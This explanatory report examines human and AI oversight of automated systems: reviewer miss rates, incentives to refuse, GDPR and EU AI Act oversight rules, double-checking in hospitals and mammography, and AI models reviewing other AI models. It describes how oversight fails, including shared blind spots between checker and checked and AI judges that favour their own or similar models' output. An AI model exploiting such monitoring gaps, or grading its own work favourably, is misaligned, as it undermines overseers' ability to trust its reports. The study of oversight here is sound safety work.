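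According to the Singapore Consensus, Microsoft argues that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. If "uncertain" means that the system reports low confidence, this criterion will miss errors the system makes confidently. A rule based on the type of action, such as deleting data or paying a new account, would send those actions to a reviewer regardless of the system's confidence.

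The evidence that handing part of the reviewing to AI relieves people is weaker. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed code reviewers, nearly all of whom had some experience of AI review. The results do not support the claim that AI review removes the difficulties caused by the volume of AI-written code. But people with too much to review may be the ones who turn to AI, so the survey can't show that AI review fails to help.

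In theory, making each check quicker should let fewer errors through. In Lijo's model, halving the time it takes to find an error also halves the number that get through, because checking remains worthwhile at lower error rates. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues partly support this, since people accepted fewer wrong answers when checking was much easier than doing the task.

The case for breaks, shifts and rotation rests mostly on reasoning. If people start missing signals within half an hour, shorter spells of watching should help. Mitchell and colleagues recommend all three measures, but they present no trial in which these helped people catch more of an AI agent's errors. They ask other researchers to evaluate their proposals.

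The case for regular practice without the system also rests on argument, and the Polish study gives a reason for caution. Its endoscopists already alternated between days with the tool and days without it, one of the rotations that Mitchell and colleagues propose. If the drop in detection was real, that much unaided work did not prevent it. Practice may still preserve skills that would otherwise disappear over several years. If the organisation records the results, it can also see how the reviewer's own miss rate is changing, which nobody can see while the system is always on.

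## Checking that the reviewer can refuse: authority, incentives and legal tests

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers had the power to overrule it. But some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

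An adviser in one of those offices could recognise a wrong classification and still have to leave it in place. Such errors count towards the conditional miss rate. If a reviewer notices 80% of a system's errors but refuses only half of those, 60% get through.

### Four conditions for refusing

| Condition | What the assessor should confirm |
|---|---|
| Authority | The reviewer can block the action without approval from anyone who gains from it |
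| Time | The reviewer can finish checking before the action takes effect |
| Safe state | Stopping the system leaves things no more dangerous than letting it continue |
| Consequences | The reviewer fares no worse after a wrong refusal than after a wrong approval |

Job titles are poor evidence of authority. In 2020 the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in England, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS reports that it had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Similarly, a clerk who holds a payment is only giving advice if a purchasing manager who is waiting for the goods can release it. An assessor can ask when the reviewer last blocked something a manager wanted, and whether it stayed blocked.

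In process plants, assessors check that an operator has enough time to act by comparing the operator's response time with the time left before harm. With software, it is often easier to make the action wait for the reviewer. The assessor then needs to know what happens if nobody answers. A busy reviewer delays the work if unanswered requests are refused by default, but lets errors through if they are approved. The wait must also be long enough for a real check. The EDPS describes social media moderators who have only seconds to judge each flagged post.

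Stopping a system can be dangerous. A payment can usually wait a day, but a self-driving car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash, and an AI agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave some records in neither place. A reviewer who knows this will hesitate to intervene. The developer can prepare a safe state, such as a database snapshot taken before the move, and the assessor should ask to see someone restore it.

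### What refusing costs the reviewer

Incentives can keep reviewers from rejecting a system's output even when they have the formal authority to do so. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that performance targets rewarded the number issued over their accuracy, and that many employees processed them without proper review. Staff could in theory have understood and overridden the system's mistakes, but this was still a common-cause failure because the pressure to recover money affected both the automated system and the people checking it.

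Reviewers may also favour their employer's interests even when they have no target to meet. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI. One AI was designed to reduce bias and another was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

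A simple calculation shows how consequences can change a reviewer's decisions. Let p be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that an action is wrong, a the cost to the reviewer of wrongly approving it, and r the cost to the reviewer of wrongly refusing it. A reviewer who wants to minimise their own expected cost refuses when

p × a > (1 − p) × r, which is the same as p > r / (a + r)

If a wrong refusal harms the reviewer as much as a wrong approval, they refuse any action that is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong refusal harms them nine times as much, they refuse only when they are more than 90% sure the action is wrong.

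At a minimum, therefore, reviewers should face no harsher consequences for a wrong refusal than for a wrong approval. If wrongly approving a command could destroy a customer database, while wrongly refusing it would waste an hour, the reviewer should refuse even if the chance of disaster is only a few per cent. The organisation should therefore penalise a wrong refusal much less than a wrong approval.

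Paperwork also discourages refusals. If the reviewer must explain every refusal in writing, right or wrong, and e is the burden of doing so, the threshold rises to (r + e) / (a + r). Once e reaches a, the blame for a wrong approval, the reviewer never gains by refusing. The EDPS suggests that operators might have to explain their rejections, which can help developers fix the system. An organisation that wants these explanations should also ask for reasons for a random sample of approvals.

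### What a low override rate can reveal

A low override rate, like a high approval rate, is hard to interpret without an estimate of the system's error rate. Every error the reviewer corrects is an override, so

share of errors caught ≤ override rate / system's error rate

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that job-centre advisers changed fewer than 1 in 100 of the program's classifications. If the program was wrong about 5% of people, the advisers corrected less than a fifth of its errors.

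The evidence is less clear for VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The EDPS cites an external audit which found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers could have corrected at most a quarter of VioGén's errors if it was wrong in 20% of cases, but all of them if it was wrong in 2%. A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are effective, because they may be rejecting correct outputs.

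Interviews and logs can reveal other signs of weakness:

- Refusals need a written reason or a manager's agreement, but approvals need one click.
- Refusals become rarer before deadlines or at the end of a target period.
- Managers often reverse refusals, and nobody records why.
- Reviewers tell colleagues about doubts that they don't act on.

An approval in the log may not be a person's own work. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, cites a 404 Media report that several contractors hired to grade answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

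### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan, if those decisions are based solely on automated processing. There are exceptions, including explicit consent, but a person who consents can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

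An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign every decision. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

These criteria rule out a reviewer who is merely present. But a reviewer could meet all of them and still miss the same errors as the system, because the guidelines set no standard for how many errors a reviewer must catch.

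In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice looked at how people use an automated output in practice. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. Someone who had been refused a loan asked how the agency had calculated their score. It described its method only in general terms and argued that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time.

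The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have had a gap, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain how the score worked.

This ruling comes closer to a test of independence than the guidelines do, because it depends on how much the score determines the outcome. But a safety argument needs to show how often staff correct wrong scores, which the Court had no reason to measure. A bank might follow nearly every score because nearly all of them are right, while another might overrule many at random and so rely on them less without being any better at catching errors.

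The EDPS recommends a similar approach, though it says it is not interpreting the law. It wants organisations to presume that a system is acting on its own when people rely heavily on the system's recommendations. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to predict reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the tool. The equivalent in a safety argument would be to give such a reviewer no credit until tests justify it.

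The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so an assessor should check the text currently in force.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Under Article 14, the companies that develop these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

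- understand what it can and cannot do, and detect when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it in a safe state

The last two powers appear in the European Commission's online copy of *Article 14*. Article 26 requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

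Together, these articles cover authority and a safe state. They set no minimum time for a review, and they don't expressly protect a reviewer from being punished for refusing. McClune objects that the Act requires someone who can override the system, yet that person is the one who gets penalised. McClune also says nobody explains how to enforce the requirement. This second objection is partly too harsh, because the Act provides for fines, but there is still no agreed standard for how well an overseer must perform.

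The duty on automation bias is weak because the developer has to enable overseers to remain aware of it, but nobody has to show that they resist it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Article 14 neither acknowledges nor seriously addresses the difficulty of supervising a system that is usually right. The final text does acknowledge automation bias, but awareness alone may not change how people behave. The EDPS cites research in which people showed less automation bias after experiencing the system's failures during training.

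Whether Article 14 measures independence will depend on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can establish that there is a stop button and that the reviewer has attended a course, but only an experiment could establish that the reviewer catches the system's errors. The word "effectively" in Article 14 leaves room for regulators to demand such evidence, but the article doesn't specify a test or a pass mark.

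### Which duties apply, and when

Article 14 does not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR limits on solely automated decisions | 25 May 2018 |
| Supporting staff's knowledge of AI | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
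| Articles 14 and 26, for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance by older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The duty to train staff originally required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

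Other older systems are exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date. This exemption also covers new units of a model that was already on the market. An assessor could therefore examine a hiring system sold in 2029 that never had to comply with Article 14. AI in machinery will follow separate rules, which the Commission must align with the Act's requirements by August 2028.

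The main official guidance of 2026, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, covers which systems are high-risk. It is not binding, and it leaves guidance on the duties themselves for later. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page.

*Is my use case a high risk AI system* (Data Protection Report, 2026) quotes a passage from the draft under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". A company therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules just by adding a reviewer. Under the GDPR, by contrast, meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22, which gives companies a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do.

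### Two people for each biometric match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person's name by comparing their face with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" makes this the only part of Article 14 that comes close to requiring independence, but the two people need only be independent of each other, not of the system. The explanatory text at the start of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Both may therefore look at the same two photographs already knowing that the system has declared a match.

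Reviewers and the face recognition system may also find the same cases hard. In a search through millions of faces, the strangers most likely to produce a false match are those who look most like the person in the photograph. These lookalikes are likely to fool people too, so reviewers could do much worse on the system's false matches than on randomly chosen pairs of faces. How much a second reviewer helps with these cases depends on how far the two reviewers share the same weaknesses.

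The rule also has a large exemption for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. These are some of the areas where a false match could do the most harm.

### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

Some critics think that requiring a human reviewer can make matters worse. Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. The policies then legitimise flawed algorithms, because a government agency can point to the reviewer as a safeguard without making the algorithm any safer.

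The argument depends on how badly reviewers perform. The agency's reassurance is partly justified if a reviewer catches most of an algorithm's errors, but if the reviewer catches very few, the public may accept an algorithm it would otherwise have rejected and end up worse off than with no reviewer. Green would therefore require agencies to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that their proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could proceed.

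Elish, who studies how people and automated systems work together, calls some human operators "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology's reputation. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its safety driver had been watching a television programme on a phone. The EDPS notes that US accident investigators criticised both the driver's distraction and Uber's failure to ensure that its drivers paid attention. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

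The prospect of blame might make reviewers more careful. In the calculation above, it makes a wrong approval worse for the reviewer, and so makes refusal more attractive. But it can't help a reviewer stop an error they have no way of seeing. A company that expects someone else to take the blame may also have less incentive to fix the system. The EDPS recommends that investigators look at the design of alerts, procedures and oversight tools before they blame the person on duty.

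### Proposals for better oversight

To address these problems, *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Laux, 2023) proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers may be biased or make mistakes. The EDPS summarises the proposal as six principles. Organisations would have to justify using a system and disclose how its oversight works, including any test results. Overseers would serve limited terms or rotate, make decisions together and have narrowly defined powers. People affected by a decision could challenge it in court.

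Several of these principles would make it easier for overseers to refuse. Those who rotate have less time to become loyal to the system's developer, and a group decision spreads the personal risk of saying no. But a new panel may read the same misleading record as the last one, so rotation would not remove errors the panel shares with the system. Publishing test results would do more to reveal those errors. Laux accepts that the proposal can't guarantee safe AI, and the EDPS warns that it may fail where an organisation's own norms are biased.

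An EDPS paper lists twelve mistaken assumptions behind human oversight. They include the beliefs that operators have the authority and tools to override a system, that the system will hand over unusual cases, and that a person's involvement means the decision isn't automated. The paper illustrates the assumptions with cases and studies, but doesn't estimate how common each one is.

The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time for each review, decent working conditions, practice with examples of system failures, and assurance that they won't suffer for overriding the system. It also calls for regular external audits of how far operators depend on the system's output. These measures could make oversight more effective, but the EDPS agrees with Green that oversight can't make up for a fundamentally flawed system. It wants institutions to review such systems before deployment and prohibit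 those that violate fundamental rights.

The EDPS also sees an urgent need for standard measures of how well overseers detect and correct errors. Without them, proof of legal compliance can support a claim that a reviewer has the authority to refuse, but it can't be used to estimate the reviewer's conditional miss rate.

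## Adding a second reviewer, human or AI

When one reviewer is not enough, organisations usually add another, as EU law does for biometric matches. The second reviewer can help only with errors that the first one let through, so the chance of an uncaught error becomes

P(uncaught error) = P(system errs) × P(first reviewer misses it) × P(second reviewer misses it, given that the first did)

The second reviewer usually misses a larger share of the errors that got past the first reviewer than of all the system's actual errors, because errors that get past one person tend to be harder than average. This is the same covariance problem, here between the two reviewers' misses.

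### Two nurses for one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The nurses nearly always did the second check when the rules required one, but rarely did it independently. Most checks were "primed", meaning the second nurse already knew what the first had concluded, for example because the first had read out the dose.

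Medication errors were no less frequent or serious with primed double-checks than with single checks. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. The study was observational, so if nurses used single checks mainly for simpler doses, the comparison may understate any benefit of double-checking.

A summary by Patient Safety Learning (2020) notes that errors were less likely and less serious when nurses asked for a second check that no rule required. A nurse who asks for help may have a particular doubt, which gives the second nurse something to look for. Nurses who ask may also be more careful in general.

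The wider evidence is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies, only three of them randomised. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the 13 were of good quality, and that only one of those linked double-checking to fewer errors. Hospitals also tend to record only that a second check took place, which is weak evidence that the second nurse worked anything out.

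Zhao and colleagues describe how two checkers can rely on each other. Each may pay less attention because the other is also responsible, and a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. This can cancel the benefit of a second check even if the two checks are independent. If one careful nurse misses 20% of errors, two nurses who each miss 45% because they count on each other will together also miss about 20%, and they will use twice as much nursing time.

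### Hiding the first reader's verdict

Breast screening provides much better data, because many programmes have two people read every mammogram and later learn which women had cancer. In England, a third reader or a group settles any disagreement. The software can hide the first reader's decision from the second, and some centres use this option while others don't. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared the two arrangements using the records of 1,119,191 women. For women at their first screening, the estimated chance that the second reader would recall them for more tests was:

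| First reader's decision | Second reader recalls, first decision visible | Second reader recalls, first decision hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 74.7% | 69.8% |
| No recall | 2.32% | 2.33% |

Second readers were more likely to agree with a recall if they could see the first reader's verdict, but seeing an all-clear made no difference. When the first reader misses a cancer, the verdict is an all-clear, so these figures give little reason to think that hiding verdicts would catch more missed cancers. Centres that hid the verdict found cancer in 0.88% of women and the others in 0.86%, a gap that could easily be chance. Hiding the verdict may have reduced false alarms, since 22.1% of recalled women had cancer at centres that hid it and 20.6% at the others. However, first readers also recalled fewer women at the centres that hid it, so the centres probably differed in other ways.

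A Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite found a larger effect. Screening caught 83% of cancers when the second reader was blinded and 76% otherwise, so blinding was associated with almost 30% fewer misses. It also led to more biopsies of women without cancer. The Dutch programme had no arbitration and recalled every woman either reader wanted to recall, which may partly explain the difference.

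Blinding removes one reader's influence on the other, but both still find the same cancers hard to see. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 Dutch mammograms, each read by two radiologists who could not see each other's decisions. The first readers found 616 cancers and the second readers another 82. A supervisor found 6 more by following up concerns raised by the staff who took the X-rays. A further 162 were interval cancers, diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next was due.

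These counts allow a rough estimate of how dependent the second readers' misses were on the first readers'. The first readers missed 250 of the 866 cancers, or 29%. The second readers came from the same team of 13, so they were probably about as accurate overall. If their misses had been independent of the first readers', they would have missed about 72 of those 250 cancers, but they missed 168, or 67%.

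Part of that gap arises because some interval cancers were not visible at screening. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme and found that 69% of the mammograms showed nothing abnormal even in retrospect. If the same share of the Dutch interval cancers was invisible, the first readers missed about 18% of the visible cancers, and the second readers missed about 41% of those the first had missed. That 41% lies between moderate and high dependence on the THERP scale, even though the two readers, both trained specialists, never saw each other's answers.

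The second readers still raised the number of cancers found by 13%, but they also added 612 recalls, of which 530 were false alarms. Coolen and colleagues caution that radiologists might read differently without a second reader, so the first readers may have found more than 616 cancers if they had worked alone.

### AI and radiologists in the MASAI trial

Radiologists are scarce, so screening programmes would like AI to do some of the second reader's work. The largest completed test is a Swedish randomised trial called MASAI, with 105,934 women. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas, so it advised the radiologists as well as sorting the mammograms, and all of them could see its opinion.

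*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the interval cancers.

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
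| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, found 29% more cancers and raised no more false alarms, which is strong evidence for replacing much of the second reading.

The evidence that the AI arrangement missed fewer cancers is weaker. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its aim of showing that the AI arrangement was not much worse on this measure, but it did not show that it was better.

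The rates work out at about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so the AI group had only about 11 fewer, despite having 76 more cancers found at screening. If the two groups were equally healthy, most of the extra cancers would not have been diagnosed within two years if screening had missed them. Finding them early may still save lives, though some might never have caused harm. Sensitivity rose partly because these extra cancers count as catches with AI but would not have counted as misses under standard reading. An assessor who wants to know what gets past a barrier should therefore give more weight to the interval cancers. A new English trial, expected to involve nearly 700,000 women, may give more precise results (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

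### Whether people and AI miss the same cancers

MASAI cannot show how much human and machine errors overlap, because its radiologists saw the AI's marks. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, provides more direct evidence. It tested versions of the AI, including the one used in MASAI, on past mammograms. The MASAI version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and to 45.0% of the interval cancers.

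The AI's misses overlap heavily with people's. It failed to give a top score to 13% of the cancers people caught and 55% of the interval cancers, which people didn't catch, although some of those were probably invisible at the time. It still gave the top score to almost half of the interval cancers, so it could add protection if someone acted on those scores. Acting on them is difficult because healthy women get top scores too.

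The newer version of the AI gave top scores to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening but only 44.5% of the interval cancers. It had improved only on the cancers that radiologists already caught. A buyer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss that it was no better than before as a backup for radiologists.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did use AI as a separate reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a high enough AI score sent the case to a group discussion even if neither radiologist was concerned. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. The confidence interval ran from no difference to 9% more.

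The group discussion may have been a weak point. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the group recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by one radiologist alone, but only 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone. Among the women recalled, cancer was found in 3.4% of those the radiologist had flagged and 22% of those the AI had flagged. The radiologists may have been too quick to dismiss the AI, or they may have been good at picking out its few sound warnings, which would also explain the high yield. Counting interval cancers among the dismissed cases, as the investigators planned to do, would help settle this.

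### An AI that checks another AI

People who review AI systems increasingly use a second AI to help. It can read every output, including parts that a person would skip for lack of time. But it may miss the same errors as the system under review, and the reviewer may then be reassured because it flagged nothing.

Suppose a system makes 100 errors and a reviewer working alone misses 40. With a helper, the reviewer misses 5% of the errors the helper flags but 55% of those it doesn't.

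| Helper | Errors flagged | Flagged errors missed | Unflagged errors missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 40 | 40 |
| Errs on different cases from the system | 60 | 3 | 22 | 25 |
| Shares most of the system's errors | 20 | 1 | 44 | 45 |

On these invented figures, a reviewer does worse with a helper that flags fewer than 30 of the 100 errors than with no helper. This is a realistic concern, because in experiments by Shi and colleagues, people with AI assistance corrected fewer of the AI's errors. Showing the helper's findings only after the reviewer has finished should reduce the problem, though the reviewer may then do a quicker first pass because they expect help.

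Measuring how often two models share errors is harder than it may seem, because accurate models agree most of the time anyway. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them even if their errors are independent. If they agree on 91%, their agreement is halfway between that chance level and perfect agreement.

Goel and colleagues (2025) developed a chance-adjusted measure of this kind that focuses on mistakes. As Ghanem summarises their results, the errors of different models became more alike as the models became more capable, and models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. Both findings weaken the case for having one leading model check another. Replacing an older AI checker with the newest model may improve accuracy but reduce independence. Earlier work by Panickssery and colleagues, also cited by Ghanem, found that models recognise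 their own writing and rate it more favourably than people do.

Combining different models can help even when they share some errors. Ghanem notes that in Ron and colleagues' experiment with coding agents, majority voting among three programs cut average failures from about 387 to 131.

Choosing a model from another company only partly solves the problem. Ghanem points out that companies train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same base model. He cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs in which nine models made broadly the same coding errors. A conventional program analyser or proof checker doesn't learn from that data, so it is a more independent check than another language model for the faults it covers.

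### Eleven AI reviewers and a hundred errors

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) measured what a group of AI reviewers would miss. Working with Claude, Litvak put 100 errors into ten psychology papers by altering the text or deleting important parts of it. Eleven AI configurations, including two commercial review tools, then looked for problems.

The best of the eleven systems found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst found 30. Together they found 93. Running the same general-purpose model three times found no new errors, so the gain came from using different systems. But the systems' misses were far from independent. Seven errors were missed by all eleven, whereas multiplying their miss rates, which assumes independence, gives an expected 0.02.

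All seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about pre-registration (publishing a study's plan in advance) and about whether the paper reported every measure and exclusion. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked. No system asked about the missing statements. To notice an omission, a reviewer has to know what should be there. A person with a checklist of required statements might do better than an eleventh AI, but this is a guess, because the experiment included no human reviewers.

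The results don't include a false alarm rate, which matters when the best system made 512 comments on ten papers. An AI also decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak only spot-checked the errors and the matches. Companies have released stronger models since the last runs in June 2026, so the ranking is probably already out of date. The shared blind spot is still a reason to test newer models specifically on omissions.

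### Scientists and AI reviewers on the same papers

People and AI reviewers seem to notice different things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and the rest from three AI models, which could also open the papers' data and code.

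Twenty-six percent of the AI criticisms were points that no human reviewer had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. The three AI models together raised only 46% of the human reviewers' points. Even among human points that the scientists rated correct, significant and well supported, the models missed about 41%. The models commented on most of the parts of each paper that the human reviewers did, but often criticized them for different reasons.

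The AI reviewers were best at laborious checks, such as testing statistical assumptions and comparing a paper's description with its code. One scientist admitted that they don't regularly read code because it takes too long. People were better at knowing what is normal in a field. One model criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its analysis, which CERN doesn't expect of its authors. Another faulted a paper on air pollution for not correcting a known bias, although the paper contained a procedure for doing so.

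The models also repeated one another more often than human reviewers did. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two different reviewers of a paper, the two made the same point in 21% of AI pairs, 5% of human–AI pairs and 3% of human pairs. Part of this difference comes from the format, because the models could make at most five points each and probably all chose the most prominent ones, whereas the average human review made nearly nine. Editors also tend to pick human reviewers with different expertise. But the human–AI figure is close to the human figure despite the short AI reviews, which suggests that one AI model adds more to a human panel than a second or third model adds to the first.

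These figures measure how much the reviewers' criticisms overlap. They support pairing a person with an AI, but an assessor can't use them to work out how many errors the pair would miss, because nobody knows every fault in the 82 papers.

### Which second reviewer to choose

The best second reviewer is the one who catches the most errors that the first reviewer misses, even if that reviewer is less accurate overall. Suppose a system makes 100 errors and the first reviewer misses 20. One candidate misses only 15 of the 100, but these include 12 that the first reviewer also missed, so 12 errors get past both reviewers. Another candidate misses 25, spread evenly across the 100, so only 5 get past both.

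More accurate candidate: 20 × 60% = 12 errors get through

Less accurate candidate: 20 × 25% = 5 errors get through

An independent candidate would be the better choice in this example even with a miss rate of 50%, since only 10 errors would get through. Litvak's results include a real case, in which the best system found 71 errors. Four of the systems that an organisation might have added to it found more errors than the commercial tool Refine.ink, which found 57, but Refine.ink caught more of the errors that the best system missed than any of those four did. Refine.ink also cost about $50 a paper, compared with 30 cents for the best system.

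The calculation assumes that either reviewer can stop the action alone. If the action stops only when both object, every error that either one misses gets through. With the less accurate candidate, that would be 40 errors, twice as many as with the first reviewer alone. Letting either reviewer stop the action produces more false alarms, such as the Dutch mammogram readers' 530 unnecessary recalls. The organisation therefore needs someone to settle disagreements, preferably with new evidence.

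If nobody has measured which errors each candidate reviewer misses, the assessor can look at how each one's evidence, method and training differ from the first reviewer's. When a programmer reviews an AI agent's code, a colleague with the same background who reads the same change is likely to miss many of the same faults. A security tester who tries to break into the running software may miss more faults in total, but will find some that neither programmer could see by reading the code.

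## Testing with planted errors and deciding how far to rely on the reviewer

Planted errors let an assessor measure a conditional miss rate directly. Bridges and colleagues rank four kinds of evidence for a plant operator's claimed failure rate, from weakest to strongest: expert judgement, generic industry data, a calculated prediction, and data from the site. A planted-error test provides site data.

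Safety arguments about AI often rest on an assumed rate of reviewer success. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated a system that flags mistakes in US food assistance cases for staff to check before any money goes out. The simulation assumes that staff correct 80% of the real errors they check, and that success on one error is independent of success on another. The cost comparison held when Chohlas-Wood varied the 80% figure, but the figure is still an assumption, and Chohlas-Wood calls for pilots that measure how well reviewers handle the flags in their normal work.

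### The test in six steps

1. List the types of error that the safety argument relies on the reviewer to catch.
2. Collect real errors of each type that this system has made.
3. Plant them in the reviewer's normal work, without notice and about as rarely as real errors occur.
4. Record how many the reviewer misses, and how many sound outputs the reviewer wrongly rejects.
5. Test comparable reviewers who work without the system's output, both on errors in general and on the planted ones.
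6. Repeat the test after any change of model, staff or volume of work.

In the second step, the source of the errors can bias the result. Incident reports contain errors that a reviewer has already missed, so a test built from them makes reviewers look worse than they are. Reviewers' own rejection notes have the opposite bias because they contain only errors that reviewers caught. It is better to draw outputs at random and examine them far more thoroughly than a reviewer could. US states do this every month for food assistance. Auditors re-examine a random sample of cases, interview the households again, and record the type and cause of each error. This takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If a system errs on 0.5% of its outputs, auditors have to examine about 8,000 outputs to find 40 errors.

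Made-up errors take less work to prepare, but testing with them can greatly overstate a reviewer's reliability, because simple ones such as Beck and colleagues' swapped digits are much easier to catch than subtler ones.

Reviewers should see each planted error with whatever the system originally said about it, because the test is meant to include the system's influence on them. The software must stop the error from taking effect if the reviewer approves it, for instance by sending an approved code change to a copy that nobody uses. Reviewers can know that tests happen, as long as they don't know when.

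Wrong rejections matter because a reviewer who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero. The fifth step takes the miss rate from the reviewer's unaided performance on errors in general. It also uses their unaided performance on the planted errors to distinguish misses caused by the system's influence from misses on errors that are hard for both the system and the reviewer.

### False weapons in airport X-rays

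Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for many years. Threat image projection (TIP) software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it had added an item. If it had, the screener looks at the bag again without it. If not, staff inspect the bag further. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

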